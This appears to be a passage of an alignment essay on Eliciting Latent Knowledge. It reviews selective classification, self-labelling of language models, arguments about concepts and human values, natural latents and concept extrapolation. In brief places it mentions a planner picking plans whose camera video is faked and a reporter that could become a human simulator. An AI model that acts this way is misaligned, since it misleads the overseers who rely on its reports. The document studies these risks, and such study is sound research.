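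*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) assumes that the truth is one of a known set F of hypotheses. Its learner keeps the hypotheses that fit all m training examples and answers a case only when they all agree on it. The paper proves that no learner guaranteed never to err can answer more. The proof is the two-worlds argument. If a learner answered a case on which two of the remaining hypotheses disagree, the one it contradicted might be true.

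If F is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner answers at least this share of new cases:

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that share is more than 99%. If F is infinite, the share can drop to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the hypotheses are all the straight lines that could separate YES from NO, and the learner has to reject practically every new case, however many examples it has seen.

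These results apply only partly to ELK, because the 99% refers to new cases drawn from the same source as the training examples, whereas ELK is about cases outside E. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) considers test cases that come from a different source or that an adversary has altered. Its learner can still guarantee individual answers, and the paper shows that for some simple geometric problems it can do so for a large share of the cases.

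But they still need the truth to be in F, which is hard to arrange for a reporter. A small F may leave out the direct translator. If F contains every neural network of some large size, then for almost any hard case it will include two networks that fit the easy data equally well, one answering YES and the other NO. The learner then has to abstain nearly everywhere outside its training data.

An agent can also stay safe by asking for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. They give an algorithm whose total shortfall in reward and total number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so the agent needs help less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by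 Asking for Help* (2024) bears directly on accumulating errors because it guarantees that the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average chance per step, goes to zero. But the mentor has to know what to do in unfamiliar situations, and ELK is about plans whose results no available mentor can judge.

### Training a model on its own labels

Language models can improve by training on labels that no person supplied. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given all the other labels. Next, it fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled correct. It normally keeps the change if the labels now predict one another better, but occasionally keeps a worse set so that the search doesn't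 get stuck.

A Llama model trained on the resulting labels judged 77.0% of maths solutions correctly, against 78.1% after training on correct labels. The researchers also tried a task that people do badly, picking which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 79.7%, against 80.5% after training on the true answers. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on another task dropped only moderately, because the method can revise earlier labels, which the collection of reporters in the 2022 scheme can't do.

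In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the information was already in the pretrained model. On their account, methods of this kind search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which the model assigns the highest joint probability. Their own algorithm redraws one answer at a time, given all the others. The model determines which sets of answers score well before the search begins, so the rounds only bring out what it already contains. This is close to Flint's picture of one update carried out in steps. However, the paper's proofs are about accuracy and don't cover conservativeness.

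In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (early 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much repetition itself adds. They had a model label examples, put those labels into its prompts, and had it label again. Two rounds gave most of the benefit, and more rounds improved prompting accuracy by at most 1 or 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on much larger training sets raised accuracy by about 10 points when the labels were correct. Fine-tuning on the model's own labels mostly did not help, and in some runs accuracy fell to 50–55%, little better than guessing.

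Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but only someone who already had the correct labels could have identified the peak.

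## Whether extending a concept requires knowing human values

Flint doubts that the easy examples hold enough information. On Flint's view, people extend a concept to a new kind of situation partly according to what they want, and a set of factual answers doesn't record what they want. Miles had presented this in February 2022 as a threat to one of ELK's main attractions, which is that nobody has to teach a machine human values. If a reporter answers factual questions truthfully, people can find out everything relevant about a plan and judge it by their own values. The training questions therefore ask only about facts, such as where the diamond is, and never whether a plan is worth carrying out. But a complicated plan may lead to situations in which people would change their concepts, and a system that had learned their present concepts perfectly would still be unable to predict those changes.

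Charlie Steiner, replying to Miles, recognised the pattern from attempts to define logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. People mostly want these for planning, so a good definition has to take account of what the planner wants.

Flint, Shimi and Miles built the informal half of their argument on this claim. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People revise their concepts when they meet unfamiliar situations.
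2. Several revisions usually fit the facts.
3. People choose among these revisions according to their goals.
4. The training data contain only answers to value-free questions.
5. So a procedure that extends concepts correctly, however strange the situation, knows something about human values that it can't have learned from its training data.

Miles's claim is only about situations far from the training data. It is a problem for ELK in general because, if a method can safely answer one new case, the repeated step is supposed to extend it to those situations.

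### The pilot, the diamond and the dog

The paper's everyday example is a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots for legal and practical reasons. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without a locally valid licence. The organisers could sensibly classify this pilot in more than one way, and they chose according to their goals.

This supports the first three steps as a description of how people behave. But the paper also says that there was a fact about whether each pilot was licensed, and the newcomer plainly was not. The organisers had to decide whether the licence was still the distinction they needed. A reporter that was asked only which pilots held a licence could have kept answering correctly.

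The diamond is a harder test because the question about it looks purely factual. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamonds as an example because they seem easy to define, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Flint, Shimi and Miles imagine that the diamond has turned into "carbonprime", a substance in a fundamentally new physics. The definition helps little if the new physics has no exact equivalent of carbon. An owner who wants to cut glass might be content with anything as hard as the original, while a collector might not. Flint, Shimi and Miles conclude that extending even a value-free concept this far depends heavily on values.

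Flint added the example of a dog in reply to a reader who thought that the easy cases might reveal enough about values to show a reporter where to stop. In the example, a surgical robot finds a plan that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog's molecules now have the opposite handedness to those in all other living things, so it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would be baffled, since even an autopsy would find nothing wrong. Moving, rotating and reflecting are all simple geometric operations, but only reflecting kills the dog, and nobody would mind if the diamond were reflected. Flint thinks a system would have to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to tell which changes matter.

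The comparison changes the question as well as the object, though. Flint asks about the diamond's location but about the dog's health. The mirrored dog is clearly still in the operating theatre, so its location is not in doubt, and the word "healthy" already involves values. Physics also explains part of the difference, because a diamond's crystal lattice is identical to its mirror image and a dog's proteins are not. A predictor could represent that difference without knowing what anybody wants.

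Quartz is a better example for Flint. Its crystals come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which rotate polarised light in opposite directions. A jeweller would not care if someone swapped one for the other, but the swap could ruin an optical instrument. We can learn from physics that the two forms differ, but not whether the difference matters.

### When to stop

Flint, Shimi and Miles pose a dilemma. If a reporter extends people's concepts to every case, it revises them before people do, and choosing the revisions people would want requires knowledge of their values. If it stops where people's present concepts no longer apply, it has to recognise that point. People have most reason to revise a concept when it stops serving their goals, so recognising the point also requires knowledge of their values. Programming in a fixed limit doesn't satisfy Flint, Shimi and Miles, who want to know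 how a method would stop even when the predictor's trace contains an excellent candidate for the concept.

One reader thought that a system could tell from the data when to decline to answer. Suppose every pilot in the easy set is either both licensed and experienced or neither. The system could detect when a new pilot has only one of these properties, and decline to answer. The reader admitted that the system would need some sense of which properties matter, because the unlicensed beginners might also happen to be the pilots named John, Sarah and Kelly.

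Flint agreed that detecting unfamiliar cases is the right aim, but pointed out that every new case is unfamiliar in some respect. For example, a diamond may be in a new position, and a useful reporter still has to answer. Flint wrote that we want to detect whether a case is "out of distribution with respect to our values". Ruling out all sophisticated plans would be safe, but a system restricted in this way would lose out to less careful competitors.

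This is a good reply to anyone who wants a reporter to stop at exactly the right place. A conservative reporter doesn't need to, because there is no limit on how often it may answer NO. It could accept new positions and rotations, which the training examples include, and refuse all mirror images. It would then wrongly reject the mirrored diamond, but that would rule out only one eccentric plan. Flint accepts that such a refusal would be good, but expects that if we programmed it in, we would soon meet another example of the same kind. Stopping early therefore requires less knowledge of values than the dilemma suggests, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that a reporter always stops early enough.

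### Cases without a true answer

Another reader found a more basic fault, which is that the set C leaves out cases without a true answer, such as a plan that grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault. The argument about values depends on these cases. Without them, repeating the step leads at most to correct answers to all the clear questions. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it wouldn't require anyone to revise a concept.

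The formal half of the argument is weaker if C includes the awkward cases. It depends on the assumption that people can find another useful predictor for every easy set between the first one and C, and this assumption gets stronger as C grows. If C includes carbonprime, we would have good reason to doubt the assumption from the start, so a strange conclusion should not surprise us.

I think this objection succeeds against the argument as written. But the vault's owner still has a problem, because a planner searches through all plans, not only those in C. The reporter's guarantee covers only plans in C, so a YES to the plan that leaves only dust would not break it. The owner therefore needs a way to know that a plan is in C before relying on a YES.

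A third reader suggested that the reporter could handle this by answering the easy cases and some clear hard ones, and answering "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner that looks for a definite YES can then keep to plans with clear outcomes. For example, we can make sure nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether each possible arrangement of molecules is a person. Of the three assumptions Flint defended, the reader disputed only the true boundary, and only the idea that it has to cover every conceivable case.

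This seems right, and the 2022 definition already allows for it, since a conservative reporter can answer NO to anything unclear. The reader conceded that people might not be able to test whether a case is ambiguous, but the reporter doesn't have to identify the ambiguous cases exactly, as long as it never answers YES to one. How limiting this caution is depends on the task. There are probably many unambiguous ways to keep a diamond safe, but there may be few unambiguous ways to do a task whose best solutions all involve things people have no concepts for.

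The reader who prompted the dog example accepted that a mirrored dog might have no clear state of health, but still thought that the training data could have a safe closure, meaning a larger set of cases that follow from the data under fairly weak assumptions, so that none of them goes too far. The simplest example is the set of cases that follow logically from the data. The repeated step would then stop at a set smaller than C.

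Logic alone extends a concept very little. If the diamond is in the left half of the vault, it must be in the vault, but the fact that it survives one plan doesn't imply that it would survive another. The reporter needs a further assumption to draw that conclusion. In the earlier example with whole numbers, the assumption was that the YES cases form one unbroken interval, which safely settled only the numbers from 4 to 8. Stopping there required no knowledge of human values. So a closure can answer the dilemma in principle, but for a neural network somebody would first have to find and justify such an assumption.

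### Open texture and natural kinds

Steps 2 and 3 are part of an older dispute in philosophy. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann argued that most of our empirical concepts have what he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies. Waismann's example is a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life after dying. We could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and nothing speakers have said or done so far determines which is correct.

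Open texture differs from vagueness because it involves possibilities that nobody has thought of, so people can't draw lines for them in advance. They can reduce vagueness by drawing a line, for instance by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. The word "mother" caused little trouble when the woman who produced the egg was always the one who carried the child. Once technology separated these roles, speakers could pick one of them, give the word several senses or coin terms such as "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts add that how people classify things depends on their purpose. In recipes, tomatoes belong with lettuce, but in biology it makes more sense to group them with oranges.

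Hilary Putnam defended a rival view of words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold", in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). When people point to a sample and call it water, the word covers whatever is the same liquid as the sample, even if nobody can yet tell which liquids those are. Putnam imagines a Twin Earth whose seas contain a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. In 1750 no one could have distinguished the two, but XYZ was not water then either. Similarly, if Archimedes had taken some other metal for gold, he would have been wrong, even by the meaning of his own Greek word. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have agreed if we had shown him that the metal behaved differently from his other samples when melted.

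If Putnam is right, step 2 fails for such words, because the nature of the samples determines one extension, which people discover. A reporter that could read a substance's structure from the predictor's trace would then need no information about values.

For Putnam, two samples are the same liquid if they share their important physical properties, but he concedes that importance is "an interest-relative notion". Structure normally matters most, but someone who uses XYZ as water may call it water. If animals on Mars looked just like tigers but had silicon-based chemistry, whether they were tigers would depend on the context. The word "jade" already covers two minerals with quite different compositions.

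LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* that earlier speakers used the word "fish" vaguely, and that scientists refined its meaning rather than discovered that whales are not fish. He argues that chemists likewise refined the word "water" when they decided to include heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. Massimi (2012) raises a difficulty for this account in *Dwatery ocean*. According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of what people can know.

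The argument that extending a concept requires knowing human values has trouble whichever side is right. If the nature of the samples settles a new case, the case has a true answer that can be found without knowing human values. If past use leaves the case open, the case has no true answer until people decide, so it doesn't belong in C and a reporter can't get it wrong. Giving a correct answer requires knowing values only if "correct" means what people would settle on after revising their concepts, which is close to how Miles put it. We might well want an AI that could predict this, but narrow ELK doesn't require it.

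### When a concept is certain to carry over

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which one model's concepts must be expressible in another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas.

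Each agent's variable must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once you know the variable's value, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. A variable satisfies a second condition, redundancy, if you can work out its value from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is very nearly a natural latent, because you can estimate it precisely from either region, and once you know it, the details of one region give you almost no information about the other.

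The theorem is that Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent. If it is, X₁ and X₂ each determine its value, so they share that information. Λᴮ mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it contains all the information they share and therefore determines Λᴬ. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice to be sure in both cases, Λᴬ must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

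Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is a predictor. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, Bob's variables determine it, and a direct translator exists regardless of what anyone values. But in practice most interesting natural latents are approximate, and some pairs of observables have none. The theorem also doesn't identify the translation. Wentworth and Lorell leave people to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

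The theorem tolerates small errors, but it measures them as averages over all cases. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂ bits, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond in one case out of 1,000, and the camera shows a perfect fake in each of those cases. The video then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, but a planner that searches for good-looking videos may choose exactly the cases where it is gone. The result explains why many ordinary concepts carry over, but it doesn't provide the worst-case guarantee that ARC wants.

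### Concept extrapolation

In the podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from AXRP, Armstrong, then a researcher at the company Aligned AI, starts from the difficulty of extending concepts. He uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind somebody's goals break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending those concepts past the point where they break down. The cases range from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change of ontology. Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor, as mass did when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of heat.

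Armstrong largely agrees with step 3. He wants concepts to extrapolate well, and says that what counts as "well" is a judgement based on our values. But he doesn't conclude that the task is impossible. He knows of no theory showing that it can succeed or that it must fail, and thinks the question is mainly one for experiment. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that AI alignment requires concept extrapolation.

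One of Armstrong's toy tasks uses images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. The label is "zero" when both are zeros and "one" when both are ones, so the labels fit a rule about the top digit, the bottom digit or any single stroke of either. If the system then sees many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, or the reverse, it can distinguish the two digits as separate features. The useful candidates for the rule are now the top digit and the bottom digit. Unlabelled data can thus narrow the possible extensions of a concept, but not to the one the labeller intended.

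This bears on step 5 because such a system receives information besides labels. The predictor's training data may show people acting on their values, and the predictor's trace might then contain a model of how those people would revise a concept. Getting a reporter to use that model is a further problem, because the reporter would have to give the answer that well-informed people would give without becoming a human simulator.

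The designers' choices can also bring in knowledge of human values. Armstrong's example is a filter that treats list-format articles as likely clickbait. The rule mentions only an article's form, but whoever writes it has judged which articles are bad for readers. He expects that choices about how a system extrapolates could carry a lot of such knowledge without the designers realising it. A successful identifier's knowledge of values would therefore be less mysterious than step 5 suggests, although none of these sources guarantees that the identifier would have enough.

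When several extrapolations remain, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture that does reasonably well by all of them. This fails if two of them are exact opposites, such as one that favours a high bank balance and one that favours a low one. He would ignore a sudden reversal of that kind unless something in the person's behaviour suggested it. He thinks it is harder to get the right extrapolation among the candidates. If a system trained on videos of happy people already has both more videos and actual happy people among its candidate goals, he thinks most of the problem is solved.
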